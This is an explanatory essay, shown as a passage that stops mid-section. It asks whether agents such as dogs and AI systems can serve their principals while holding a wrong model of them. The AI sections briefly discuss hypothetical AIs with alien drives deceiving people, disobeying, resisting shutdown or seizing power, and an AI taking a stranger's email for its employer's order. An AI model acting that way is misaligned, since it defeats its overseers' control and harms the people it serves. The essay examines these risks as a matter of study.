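# Can an agent behave as intended while holding a wrong model of its principals?

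## What the question asks, and what scientists rejected about dogs

Many agents act for someone else, as a sheepdog does for a shepherd, an employee for a firm, and an AI system for its users and the company that trained it. Such an agent usually has some model of the people it serves, and that model can be wrong. Researchers in animal behaviour and artificial intelligence ask whether the agent can still do what those people want. In animal behaviour, the usual example is the domestic dog. In artificial intelligence, developers want to know whether good conduct during testing will last.

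In the popular version of the dog example, a dog mistakes its household for a wolf pack and its owner for the top wolf, but behaves well anyway. This version relies on a theory that biologists and veterinarians have largely abandoned, for reasons that are often misreported.

### Terms

A *principal* is a person or organisation that an agent acts for. A principal who also watches, trains or corrects the agent is an *overseer*. A woman who teaches her puppy to sit is both, while her father, whom the dog keeps company, is only a principal.

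The agent's *model of its principals* is whatever inside the agent represents their perceptions, knowledge, wishes or role and guides its actions. It may be as detailed as one old colleague's understanding of another, or as simple as a dog's expectation that the person holding the lead is about to go out.

*Behaving as intended* means doing what the principals want done, whatever the agent's reasons. If an owner wants a dog to come when called, the dog behaves as intended whether it comes out of affection, for liver treats or from habit. The definition has to leave reasons out because if behaving as intended required understanding the principals, no agent that misunderstood them could do it, and the question would be settled in advance.

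A *wrong model* contains something false about the principals. A dog has one if it mistakes the neighbour who feeds it on weekdays for its owner. A *thin model* leaves out most facts about the principals but may contain nothing false. A dog might register that a certain woman fills the bowl, opens the door and comes back in the evening, but not what her job is or why she keeps a dog. An agent can also have no model of its principals, like a thermostat that keeps a family warm although nothing in it represents the family.

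Error and ignorance tend to cause different kinds of trouble. An agent with an incomplete model has nothing to go on in situations the model does not cover, while an agent with a wrong model acts on it with whatever confidence it has built up over years of success.

### Two rules and a sausage

Suppose a dog has learned one of two rules, "obey whoever holds the food" or "obey the owner", and nobody knows which. Four situations come up.

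| Situation | "Obey whoever holds the food" | "Obey the owner" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, holding the dinner bowl, tells the dog to sit. | Sits for the owner | Sits for the owner |
| On a walk the owner calls with treats in hand, while an empty-handed passer-by whistles. | Goes to the owner | Goes to the owner |
| The owner, carving a roast, sends the dog to its bed, while a guest without food pats the sofa. | Goes to its bed | Goes to its bed |
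| In the park a stranger with a sausage calls the dog, and the empty-handed owner calls it back. | Goes to the stranger | Goes to the owner |

A dog that follows the food rule has, in effect, a false picture of who its principal is. At dinner, on the walk and beside the roast, this does no harm and doesn't show in the dog's behaviour, and a thousand more dinners would not reveal it. In situation *s*, the food rule leads the dog to do *f*(*s*) and the owner rule leads it to do *g*(*s*). Watching the dog can change the odds between the two rules only in situations where *f*(*s*) ≠ *g*(*s*), because wherever *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) its behaviour is equally probable under both.

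A wrong model doesn't show in an agent's behavior until a situation arises in which it leads to a different act than the right model would. A long good record is therefore evidence about the kinds of situation in the record, and its length adds little about any other kind. Whether the wrong model matters in practice depends on whether such a situation ever arises and what is at stake when it does. A dog that follows the food rule will behave well for life if no stranger ever offers it food, but a burglar may try to exploit the rule by bringing a steak.

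In the park scene, the dog that trots off to the stranger may be wrong about whom it works for, or it may know who its owner is and want the sausage more. An observer could test this by repeating the scene with a dog that has just eaten its fill. If the dog still takes orders from the person with the food, a mistaken rule explains its behavior better than appetite does. A single surprising act shows that the owner assumed something wrong about the dog, but it takes further cases to identify the wrong assumption.

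### From a zoo enclosure to the living room

The theory of the household pack began with captive wolves. In *Expression Studies on Wolves* (1947), Schenkel described packs at the Basel zoo, where up to ten animals lived in an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. Violent rivalries broke out within each sex every winter. Males and females had separate rank orders, and the top male and top female, the "alpha" animals, kept their places by constantly suppressing competitors.

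Schenkel acknowledged that there were no thorough studies of wolf society outside captivity, and he referred readers to animal novels, including Jack London's, for an approximate picture. He believed that wild pairs left the pack for the summer, and noted that the Basel enclosure prevented this. In a footnote, he mentioned a more accurate alternative from an American book of 1944, that a pack is simply two parents with their yearling or two-year-old offspring.

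The alpha idea reached a wide public partly through *The Wolf*, a 1970 book by the American biologist L. David Mech that stayed in print until 2022. On his personal website, *Wolf News and Information*, Mech names the book as one reason the idea took hold and calls the concept outdated.

Dog trainers applied this idea to pets. RSPCA Australia's *What is the RSPCA’s view on dominance dog training?* describes the reasoning that, because wolves live in packs under an alpha and dogs descend from wolves, dogs also live in such packs and count people as members. On this view, a disobedient dog is trying to raise its rank, and the owner corrects it by holding the top rank. Owners learned to walk through doors ahead of the dog and to eat before it did. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Debunking the “Alpha Dog” Theory*, the Monks of New Skete, whose approach emerged as a new model for dog training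 in 1978, did much to popularise the "alpha roll", in which the owner forces the dog onto its back.

Meanwhile, Mech spent 13 summers between 1986 and 1998 with a pack of wild wolves on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. The wolves there had been persecuted so little that he could watch them from as close as one metre, and he saw no contests for rank. Mech (1999), in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, concluded that a typical pack is a family in which the "alphas" are the parents. They lead because they had pups, and the young usually leave within three years to start packs of their own.

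The wolves still had a rank order. They lowered themselves to one another, licked muzzles and rolled over, and who submitted to whom was consistent. In the summers of 1990 and 1991, Mech logged 80 such acts, 61 of them toward the breeding male, who deferred just once, when he approached a female with young pups in a den. The order followed age and parenthood, and the other wolves rarely disputed it. High rank gave a wolf little control over food already in another's mouth, which wolves of every rank defended. Mech also allowed that rivalry may be intense in the few large packs with several breeding females. He made his own observations in summer, outside the breeding season.

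### Three claims, and who rejected them

The popular account runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Wolves in a pack fight one another for alpha rank.
2. Dogs see a human household as a pack of that kind.
3. Dogs cooperate with people because they see the household that way.

Mech rejected the claim about wolves as a description of the typical wild pack, but he did not dispute what Schenkel had seen. Wolves that are strangers to each other sort themselves into ranks when confined together, and Mech thought the alpha label was probably appropriate for them.

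That concession matters because a household brings together unrelated animals of two species in an arrangement somebody else made, and in that respect it resembles the Basel enclosure more than the wild wolf families of Ellesmere Island. Someone who believes a household is a pack could accept everything Mech found and still maintain that dogs in a house behave like wolves in a zoo, so the claim about dogs needed a separate refutation.

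*A fresh look at the wolf-pack theory of companion-animal dog social behavior* (2004) offered part of the case against expecting strict hierarchy in dogs. If strict hierarchy in wolves is a by-product of captivity, it is more a response to circumstances than an instinct, so descent from wolves gives no reason to expect it in dogs. Feral dogs also do not form classic wolf-type packs.

Veterinarians disputed the claim by explaining common misbehaviour in other ways. The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior's *Position Statement on the Use of Dominance Theory in Behavior Modification* (2008) says that dogs jump up because people give them attention when they do, and ignore a call because something else is more rewarding. Stealing food behind the owner's back isn't a bid for rank either, since low-ranking wild animals also take what they can while a stronger one is away. The society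 asked veterinarians to stop referring clients to trainers who teach the theory. It also cited a survey in which hitting dogs, staring them down or rolling them over frequently drew an aggressive response. That finding is stronger evidence against these methods than against the theory, because a dog that did see the house as a rank contest might also bite a person who pinned it to the floor.

The claim that dogs cooperate because they see people as pack leaders rested entirely on the idea that dogs see the household as a pack, and scientists rejected both. AVSAB instead explained cooperation as ordinary learning from reward, which a dog can use to learn to sit on command without any theory of who is in charge.

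So these critics corrected a human error, the false model of dogs that trainers and owners held. They did not show that dogs are mistaken about people, though the story is sometimes retold that way. The supposed proof that dogs hold a false model of people was the theory that they take their owners for alpha wolves. Rejecting that theory removes the proof, but it does not show that the dog's model is accurate, and the contents of that model remain unknown.

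### Do dogs have a notion of rank at all?

Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey began the argument in *Dominance in domestic dogs* (2009). They accepted dominance as a description of a relationship between two animals, but objected to treating it as a trait of an individual dog or as a motive, a wish "to be dominant" that drives aggression. In a group of neutered male dogs that could mix freely, they found clear relationships between particular pairs but no overall hierarchy. They proposed that each dog learns from the outcomes of earlier encounters and weighs how much it wants the thing in dispute. Some specialists think the critics of dominance went too far.

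Schilder, Vinke and van der Borg (2014), in *Dominance in domestic dogs revisited*, replied that dogs do have "formal" dominance, meaning status signals that pass in only one direction between two animals, whatever the occasion. They argued that human body language about status considerably resembles that of dogs, so dogs may well be able to read it in their own terms, and dominance probably plays a part between dogs and people too. They still disagreed with the trainers, warning that an owner who tries to enforce a dominant position runs considerable risks.

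Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2015) answered in *Dominance in domestic dogs*, a second paper with the same main title. They argued that an observer can measure a lopsided relationship between dogs even if the dogs are unaware of it and aren't trying to improve their place in it. Engineers have built robots that form stable hierarchies by following simple stimulus-and-response rules, without any awareness. Pet dogs also don't seem preoccupied with status in how they behave. In one study of 24 neutered dogs at a daycare centre, only 7 per cent of encounters had any competitive element.

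Schilder and colleagues had suggested that a dog with an unclear rank relationship to a person is more likely to attack when that person adopts a low posture. Bradshaw and colleagues replied that if a low posture signals submission, it ought to calm the dog, because the person is conceding what the dog supposedly wants.

The robots prove that a hierarchy can exist without any concept of hierarchy, so nobody can infer the concept from the hierarchy alone. They do not prove that dogs lack the concept. For that claim, Bradshaw and colleagues relied on parsimony and on the absence of good evidence that dogs understand human minds, a question for other experiments. Schilder and colleagues inferred a probable effect from a resemblance between two sets of signals, which is a reason to test for the effect but does not establish it. The two groups have similar practical views, since both think that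 alpha rolls do harm and that owners should be consistent.

The two explanations differ on what the dog's model of a person contains. If learning from past encounters explains all of the dog's behavior, its model is little more than a memory of what this person did before and what came of it. Some of its expectations can still be false, as when it cowers from a raised newspaper that the person is only taking to the recycling bin. If dogs do read human posture as a signal of rank, false readings should be common, since people stand up, bend down and lean over for many reasons unrelated to status.

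### Super-dominance

In *The Indispensable Dog* (2021), Clive Wynne, a psychologist at Arizona State University, brought rank back in a different form. He set out to explain why dogs, which are more competitive with each other than wolves are, cooperate readily with people and wait patiently beside a dinner table. When experimenters gave a carcass to groups of dogs and wolves raised in similar ways, the low-ranking wolves ate about as much as the high-ranking ones, while the high-ranking dogs kept the meat for themselves. When two animals had to pull on strings at the same moment to get food, the wolves succeeded and the dogs failed.

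Wynne finds it implausible that dogs have one set of social behaviours for dogs and another for humans, because this would require them to identify the species of whoever they are dealing with, and nobody has proposed a mechanism for that. Mammals learn early in life which animals to treat as companions, rather than being born able to recognise their own species. For example, a livestock-guarding dog that grows up among sheep bonds with sheep.

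Wynne proposes that dogs respond to people using the same status cues they use with one another. A superior dog holds a high posture and bites the other's muzzle, while a subordinate stays low, licks the other's mouth and passes under its head. Humans similarly signal high status by raising the head and standing upright, and low status by kneeling and kissing. An owner who stands over a dog, strokes its head and lets it lick near the owner's mouth unknowingly gives and receives these signals all day. The owner also decides when the dog eats, where it goes and whether it mates, which is more control than any dog has over another. Wynne calls the result "super-dominance", by analogy with the supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that draws an exceptionally strong response.

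This account differs from the trainers' theory because it involves no contest for the owner to win. According to Wynne, a trainer who hands out treats, pats the dog's head and accepts its "kisses" expresses more dominance than one who insists on going first through every door.

The hypothesis so far rests more on logic than on data. It predicts that dogs will treat people differently depending on people's stature and control over things dogs want. Wynne suggests these predictions as lines of research and notes that even basic observations of how dogs and people live together at home are missing. Bradshaw and colleagues had earlier objected that there was no evidence that dogs read human posture as rank, and that objection still applies. They also interpreted licking at the mouth as a friendly gesture that developed from pups' begging for food. On Ellesmere Island, Mech could not distinguish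 that kind of submission from begging either. If the lick is mainly a way of keeping on good terms, one of Wynne's main signals of subordination is much weaker evidence.

If Wynne is still right, the dog's model of its owner would be incomplete, but it would not contain the error the popular story described. The dog would not mistake a person for a dog, because it would not sort its companions by species. It would correctly register that this individual controls the food and the doors. Mistakes would appear when a person's posture did not match their control. For example, a wheelchair user who feeds and walks the dog sits low but controls both the food and the doors. If posture carries much weight, the dog should be slower to defer to that person than to a tall visitor who controls neither, and it would be wrong about which of them to heed.

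### Attachment

Research on attachment hardly mentions rank. The psychiatrist John Bowlby described attachment in children as a lopsided bond in which one party depends on the other and uses that person as a secure base. The standard measure is the strange situation test, which Mary Ainsworth and a colleague developed for infants. The child enters an unfamiliar room with its mother, a friendly stranger arrives, and the adults leave and return in a fixed order while observers record what the child does.

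József Topál, Ádám Miklósi and two colleagues adapted the procedure to dogs in *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (1998). They tested 51 dogs with their owners and found patterns of attachment behaviour toward the owner.

The most striking result came from dogs without owners. Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001), in *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, studied 60 adult dogs at two Hungarian shelters. The dogs lived in yards of 30 to 100 and met almost no one except the caretaker who fed them and cleaned up once a day. On three consecutive days, a woman they did not know took each of 40 dogs aside for ten minutes of talking, petting, walking or play. Right after the third session, each dog took the test, with that woman in the owner's role and another woman as the stranger. The other 20 dogs had no handling and met two strangers in the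 test.

After half an hour of acquaintance, the handled dogs spent less time standing at the door when their handler was in the room than the unhandled dogs did with the woman who played the same role. They also approached her more readily when she came back and were less inclined to follow the stranger out. Gácsi and colleagues judged that this met the three working criteria for attachment: the dog distinguishes the person from others and uses her as a secure base, prefers her, and responds distinctively to her leaving and returning.

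The effect appeared in only some of the dogs' behaviour. The two groups did not differ in play, exploration or how long they stayed in physical contact with the "owner", and the difference in greeting only just reached statistical significance. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the handled dogs were merely afraid of the stranger, because every dog approached the unfamiliar women and spent some time in contact with them. A simple liking for the more familiar person was harder to exclude, but they argued that liking alone would not keep a dog away from the door. They did not know whether the bond matched that of a family dog.

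Wynne cites the shelter study as a reason to be careful about comparing dogs to children, since dogs seem to form attachments faster than one would expect of humans. The result does not show whether his account or attachment is the right explanation. Posture alone cannot explain it, because the women followed the same script with handled and unhandled dogs. But half of super-dominance is control over good things, and the handler had taken the dog out of a crowded yard and offered it company.

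Other studies suggest that dogs relate to people differently than to other dogs. Sipple, Thielke and colleagues (2021), in *Intraspecific and Interspecific Attachment between Cohabitant Dogs and Human Caregivers*, found that dogs were much less likely to show signs of secure attachment to a dog they lived with than to their human caretaker. This fits poorly with the idea that the owner is simply the senior member of the pack, though Wynne could reply that owners control the food and other dogs don't.

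Bakos, Vékony and Pongrácz (2025) studied rank and attachment together in *Hierarchy-Dependent Behaviour of Dogs in the Strange Situation Test*. They tested 62 dogs from 31 homes with more than one dog, and ranked the dogs by asking owners who eats first, who wins fights, who licks whose mouth and so on. While the owner was present, high-ranking dogs showed less stress and were cooler toward the stranger. Attachment to the owner did not vary with rank, though a sample of 62 gives only weak evidence of no effect. The study also ranked dogs only against each other, not against the owner. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the dogs compete for the owner. That role is very different from a rival's or a chief's, so the explanation is still a useful corrective to the pack theory.

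What attachment implies about the dog's model depends on how literally one takes the comparison with a parent. Gácsi and colleagues mention an older view that domestication led dogs to accept humans as members of their own species. A dog that did so would hold a false model, though a harmless one in most homes. But the test does not show that dogs hold this model, because a dog can meet all three criteria with a model no richer than "a strange place is easier to bear when she is here", which is true of most owners.

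In the shelters, if the handled dogs expected the woman to remain available to them, as owners generally do, they were probably mistaken, because each handler had 20 dogs to handle and was there to run an experiment. The dogs relied on her anyway, and nothing in the fourteen minutes of the test could have revealed the mistake.

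## The view that good behaviour does not need an accurate model

On one view, an agent can behave as intended without an accurate model of its principals, because its behaviour only has to fit what they want. Breeders and trainers of guide dogs, for example, can only work on what a dog does. Breeders choose parents that are easy to live with, and trainers reward the dog for turning correctly and stopping at the kerb, so its behaviour gradually comes to fit what people want. On this view, a rule such as "stop where the pavement drops" works because it suits streets and walkers, whatever the dog believes about the person holding the harness.

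The weaker claim in this view is that an agent can behave as intended with a thin model of its principals, or with none. The stronger claim is that it can do so with a wrong model, which is harder to defend because the agent acts on its false beliefs about them.

### Guide dogs and their owners

A guide dog has its job only because its owner cannot see, so it is a good test of whether an agent has to know the main fact about its principal. *She's a dog at the end of the day* (Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues, 2017) lists what organisations assess when they select guide dogs: trainability, reactions to the surroundings, aggression, fear and stress, energy, and attachment. The assessments do not test whether a dog knows that its owner cannot see, and a dog could pass them all without knowing what blindness is.

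Only the humans around a guide dog know why it halts at the kerb. *Do guide dogs have culture?* describes how guiding spreads from one dog to another although no dog teaches it. A trainer forms an idea of which methods work while training one dog, then passes it to another trainer, who uses it on another dog. New owners also have to learn. Simone, Mondémé and Galatolo (2025), in *Becoming a co-operating pair*, studied blind trainees learning to prompt, reward and correct their dogs.

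Florence Gaunet tested whether guide dogs understand that their owners are blind. Nine guide dogs with blind owners and nine pet dogs with sighted owners first learned to get food from a container. Gaunet then blocked their access to it and recorded how they behaved towards their owners. Looking at someone works as a request only if that person can see it, so a dog that understood its owner's blindness should look at the owner less and rely more on its voice or paws.

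The guide dogs gazed at the owner and at the container as much as the pets did, and looked back and forth between the two as often. They did not whine, bark or touch the owner more. The only difference was that seven of the nine guide dogs licked their mouths audibly, against two of the nine pets, and the guide dogs did it more often and for longer. Gaunet concluded that guide dogs do not understand that their owners cannot see, and that they had learned this extra signal incidentally, without anyone setting out to teach it.

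A guide dog could learn a signal that suits a blind owner without understanding why it works. The dog licks its lips when hungry, the owner hears it and reaches for the food, and the dog licks more loudly the next time. A pet dog gains nothing extra from the noise, because a sighted owner has usually noticed its stare already.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Even if guide dogs gaze less than pets by 0.8 of a standard deviation, which statisticians would call a large difference, a standard test on two groups of nine would miss it nearly two times in three. The licking result, seven dogs against two, is also less certain than it sounds. If the owner's sight made no difference, chance would divide nine lickers at least that unevenly about 6 times in 100. The differences in frequency and duration add some support to the result.

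A dog that gazes at a blind person is also not necessarily making a mistake. People look at a blind friend while they talk, to see how the friend is taking the news, and a dog that wants food has reason to watch the one person who can fetch it. Guide dogs also grow up among sighted people and keep meeting them after they start work, so a dog could know that its owner is different and still keep a habit that works with everyone else.

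Gaunet's follow-up used toys instead of food, with 12 guide dogs and 12 pets. Owners told their dogs to fetch a toy that was out of reach, and the dogs then received either the toy or an unfamiliar object. Again the two groups did not differ in gazing, vocalising or touching. Dogs given the unfamiliar object kept "showing" where the toy was but didn't try anything new. If guide dogs had worked out that their owners respond to sound and touch, they should have used that knowledge with toys as well as food. In a third comparison, Gaunet and a colleague found that guide dogs and pets responded alike when their owners pointed or looked at something. All three studies support the same conclusion, which makes it more credible, though each was small.

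Pet dogs provide another check, because a sighted owner who turns away can't see the dog either. Savalli, Ades and Gaunet (2014), in *Are Dogs Able to Communicate with Their Owners about a Desirable Food*, put food on a high shelf and gave 29 pet dogs half a minute at a time to beg for it. When the owner faced the shelf, the typical dog looked back and forth between the owner's face and the food three times. When the owner's back was turned, the typical dog never looked back and forth between the owner and the food. Some dogs walked round to the owner's front. The dogs did not bark, whine or lick more loudly to make up for the lost eye contact, though owners may have taught them not to bark, and audible licking was rare throughout.

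Dogs react to which way a person is facing, but Savalli and colleagues could not tell whether dogs understand attention or have merely learned that begging at someone's back brings no food. The difference hardly shows in a guide dog's behaviour. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!*, a review of research on communication between dogs and people, reports that dogs prefer to communicate with people whose faces are visible. A blind owner's face is as visible as anyone's, so a dog that follows the rule "beg when you can see the face" will treat the owner as someone who is watching.

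None of this shows that the guide dog has a wrong model. It may falsely assume that its owner sees what it sees, or it may have no notion of seeing and only link faces with food, in which case its model is incomplete rather than wrong. Gaunet's conclusion is consistent with both possibilities. The guide dog is therefore good evidence that an agent can serve a principal well without knowing a central fact about that person, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while believing something false.

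### Useful false beliefs

Philosophers have argued directly that false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. Stephen Law's *new draft plantinga paper* (2009) quotes the best-known example, from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A prehistoric man called Paul meets a hungry tiger and ought to run. He might run because he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous. But he might also make the same movements because he likes the idea of being eaten, thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and wants to find one that is more likely to.

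Beliefs and desires together produce behaviour, so many pairs of belief and desire would produce any given useful action, and in many of those pairs the belief is false. Natural selection can act only on what the animal does. Plantinga uses this against people who believe in evolution but not in gods or other supernatural beings. He argues that, if they are right, the probability that human faculties are reliable is not high. One can accept that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour without accepting his conclusion about human faculties.

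Paul's false belief keeps him safe only while everything else stays the same. If he meets two tigers, he may run from the first straight towards the second because he thinks the second is more likely to eat him. If he is tired and no longer wants to be eaten, he lies down for a nap beside the tiger in front of him, because he still believes it is unlikely to eat him. His false belief needs a specially matched desire each time to produce sensible behaviour, whereas a true belief about tigers works with almost any desire, including the desire to protect a child or to hunt the tiger for its skin.

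If a supposedly false belief leads to successful action every time, it becomes doubtful that the belief is false. Law argued in a later paper that what a state in someone's head means is tied to what it makes the person do. For example, if a state combined with strong thirst regularly sends people five miles south, it probably means that there is water five miles south, and it is very unlikely to mean that the water is to the north. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, defend the same link using the example of a pocket calculator. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys, the key now marked "4" still enters a 3, because its wiring determines which number it stands for.

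The same reasoning applies to the alpha-wolf story about dogs. Suppose a dog treats its owner in every situation as someone who hands out food and opens doors, and never as a rival. Saying that the dog "really" takes the owner for an alpha wolf would be like swapping the labels on the keys. Wynne's super-dominance does involve rank, but even there the dog is responding to control that the owner really has. A false model is more than a label only if it would cause the dog to make a mistake in some actual or possible situation.

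In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs because they are useful. They set aside lucky accidents, such as a traveller who gets the departure time wrong and misses a flight that crashes, because natural selection works on what happens reliably. They also required that the false belief itself should help the believer, and that it should really be a belief.

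That last requirement rules out many popular examples, such as an animal that avoids harmless plants because a few plants are poisonous. The animal does not need a false belief that the harmless plants are dangerous to benefit from this caution. Let *p* be the probability that a plant is poisonous, *m* the harm from eating poison and *f* the loss from passing up a good meal. Avoiding the plant is the better policy whenever *pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently *p* > *f*/(*f* + *m*). If eating poison is 99 times as bad as missing a meal, the animal should avoid any plant that has more than a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous. It can correctly believe that a plant is 98 per cent likely to be safe and still avoid it. Similarly, a guide dog can stop at an empty kerb without believing that a car is coming. McKay and Dennett make the same point about people, who look before they cross a road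 even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming.

Another of their candidates, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, comes closer to a false model of an overseer. Dominic Johnson, Jesse Bering and colleagues have proposed that this belief helped human cooperation to evolve. Once people could talk, anyone who cheated risked being exposed to the whole group. Someone who believed that a god was always watching would play safe even when no human was there. If Johnson and Bering are right, a false belief about a god made people behave better towards the humans who were actually observing them.

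McKay and Dennett reply that evolution had simpler ways to get the same result. It could have given people an exaggerated fear of getting caught, or accurate beliefs and a habit of caution. They allow that these simpler routes may not have been open, since evolution has to build on what already exists, and belief in unseen agents may have already existed. They conclude that only positive illusions, unrealistically favourable beliefs such as those people hold about themselves, met all their conditions. Some researchers who commented on the article doubted that even positive illusions did, while others thought useful false beliefs were widespread. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, tried to find a position between the two.

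They also explain why a consistent falsehood tends not to last in a single mind. People who put on goggles that turn the world upside down move clumsily at first, but within days they move almost normally because their brains have learned to read the false signal correctly. A false signal can persist only if its receiver cannot check it or cannot change how it responds.

Boudry and Vlerick distinguish having no beliefs from having false ones, which Plantinga conflates. Bacteria flourish without beliefs, so survival does not require true ones, but this doesn't show that an animal guided by its beliefs can do well with false ones. Most animals manage without wings, but a bird that depends on flight needs wings that work. Similarly, an error in an agent's model does more harm the more the agent relies on that model. A thermostat can serve a family without representing it, and a guide dog can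 serve its owner by following a few simple rules, but an assistant that decides what to do by reasoning about its employer's wishes needs an accurate model of them.

### From breeding dogs to training AI

In writing about AI, the argument is mostly about motives, meaning what a system is disposed to pursue or avoid. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare natural selection to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, example by example, to improve its score. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraception, so training an AI for one goal may leave it with another.

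One answer, from 2026, is that training is more like breeding dogs than natural selection. Natural selection did not control where animals lived, but breeders choose the surroundings and decide which behaviour counts as good, as AI developers do. Breeding has produced dogs with lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent ought to work even better, because it changes each of the network's parameters directly, while a breeder has to wait for a lucky mutation.

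The comparison between dogs and AI supports this view in the case of dogs, which turned out well even though nothing in their genes spells out what people want from a companion. The AI case counts against it, because much of the optimism about AI comes from language models' ability to represent what people want and describe it on request. Optimists hope that developers will tie good behaviour to those accurate concepts. Since their argument relies on AI having a better model of people, it cannot also show that an accurate model is unnecessary.

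The comparison also raises a worry about new situations. A dog with superhuman intelligence might replace humanity with owners who played with it more. Its affection for people would have suited every home it was bred for without matching what people wanted. It is also easy to choose an animal that suits the conclusion. A hand-reared chimpanzee may maul its keeper as an adult and a golden retriever very rarely does, but neither fact shows how a neural network will behave.

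In *Bounded Alignment*, Ali Minai (2025) argues that perfect control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as those of people and animals, is impossible in principle. The creativity and independence that make such an agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai argues that the best we can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't ideal. In Minai's view, people should expect no more of AGI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

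The definition mentions only behaviour, which suits the view that accurate models are unnecessary, but it counts failures without considering how serious they are. An agent that acts acceptably 999 times in 1,000 acts unacceptably 1,000 times in a million, and those failures could be as minor as a chewed slipper or as serious as a bite. Minai's own plan for reaching bounded alignment also depends on models. Its first principle is that people and AGI agents should have adequate theories of mind for each other, so that each can work out what the other thinks and wants. On this account, mutual understanding is more likely than training for acceptable answers to produce an agent that is open to instruction and correction.

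Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote on the subject, argues that an AI with strange motives can still behave safely. He accepts as plausible Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien drives. He agrees that this would be disastrous in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals without limit, but he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. The motives that matter most in such an AI are those that keep it from resisting shutdown, deceiving people or seizing power. They don't have to resemble human motives as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses, even though they misclassify certain altered pictures that would never fool a person.

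Carlsmith writes about motives, and an agent can have good motives with an inaccurate model, or the reverse. The AI he describes may understand people well. He thinks training on human writing gives it concepts such as honesty early on, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts will shape its motives. Whether his tolerance extends to wrong models depends on the rule the AI follows. "Never disable the off switch" requires almost no knowledge of the people who installed the switch, but "Follow your principal's instructions" requires the AI to know who its principal is. An AI that mistakes a stranger's email for an order from its employer will break the second rule while trying to follow it.

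Carlsmith concedes that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case. He also concedes that an AI with a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its prohibitions do not cover. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power over people, and he wants any period in which people must rely on this to be short.

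### Where fit runs out

On all these arguments, an agent's behaviour fits the situations that shaped it. Boudry and Vlerick defend the accuracy of evolved minds, but they too accept that a mechanism that is accurate in familiar surroundings can mislead in new ones. The view can still be defended, but its defenders have to specify which new situations matter.

The guide dogs' licking suggests that habit corrects an agent's rules where errors are frequent and minor, but not where they are rare and serious. The dogs could find a signal that blind owners hear because they wanted food every day, mistakes did them little harm, and the owner's response showed them at once what had worked. Now suppose that a guide dog smells smoke at night, goes to the bedroom, and looks back and forth between its sleeping owner and the door. It might also bark out of fright and wake the owner. But nothing in its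 daily life has taught it that looking is useless here, and it will not get a second try.

People can fill some of the gaps in advance, as trainers do when they teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into traffic. This requires someone to have an accurate model of the owner and the street, even if the dog does not, and to think of the danger before it arises. Trainers know roughly what a guide dog will meet on a pavement, but Minai argues that nobody could list what an AGI will meet, because it would be built to handle situations its makers had not imagined.

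## The view that new situations demand an accurate model

A human friend staying with the guide dog's owner on the night of the fire would shout, shake the owner awake and lead the way out. Nobody has trained her for this, but she knows that the owner is asleep and blind, so she can work out that looking at the door is useless.

On the opposing view, a rule can be right by luck or because it fits the cases that shaped it, but an agent can stay right when conditions change only if it tracks what its success depends on. Theorists have tried to prove versions of this claim since 1970. Their results are about an agent and its environment, so applying them to an agent's principals requires a further argument.

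### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the boldest claim in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to events in a system to control the outcome, as a hunter swings a gun to follow a pheasant. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and measured this variation by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero if the same outcome *z* happens every time.

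The proof shows that the best possible hunter's responses to any one flight path either all hit the bird or all miss it. If some hit and others missed, he could make his results vary less by always choosing the response with the more common outcome, so he would not be the best possible hunter. Likewise, all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by sticking to one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each event in the system.

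In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator counts as a "model" if it gives one fixed response to each event. The popular reading makes a much stronger claim, that nobody can control anything without an internal picture of it. A hunter who fires straight up whatever the bird does meets the theorem's definition. If he misses every time, his outcomes have zero entropy, so he is also a perfect regulator by the theorem's standard. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

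Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He repaired the theorem by giving the regulator a different task, like that of a butler who overhears the household's plans at breakfast but gets his orders only at dinner. The butler has to remember whatever might matter for any order he could receive, and if his memory is limited, he should remember nothing else. Wentworth proved that if the possible orders are varied enough, what such an agent stores must be equivalent to the probability of every possible state of the system, given what it learned earlier. The agent needs a model because it has to be ready for many different tasks, and the later theorems rely on the same idea.

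### What an agent has to know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its surroundings change. They measured decisions by *regret*, which is how far the agent's average score falls below that of the best possible policy.

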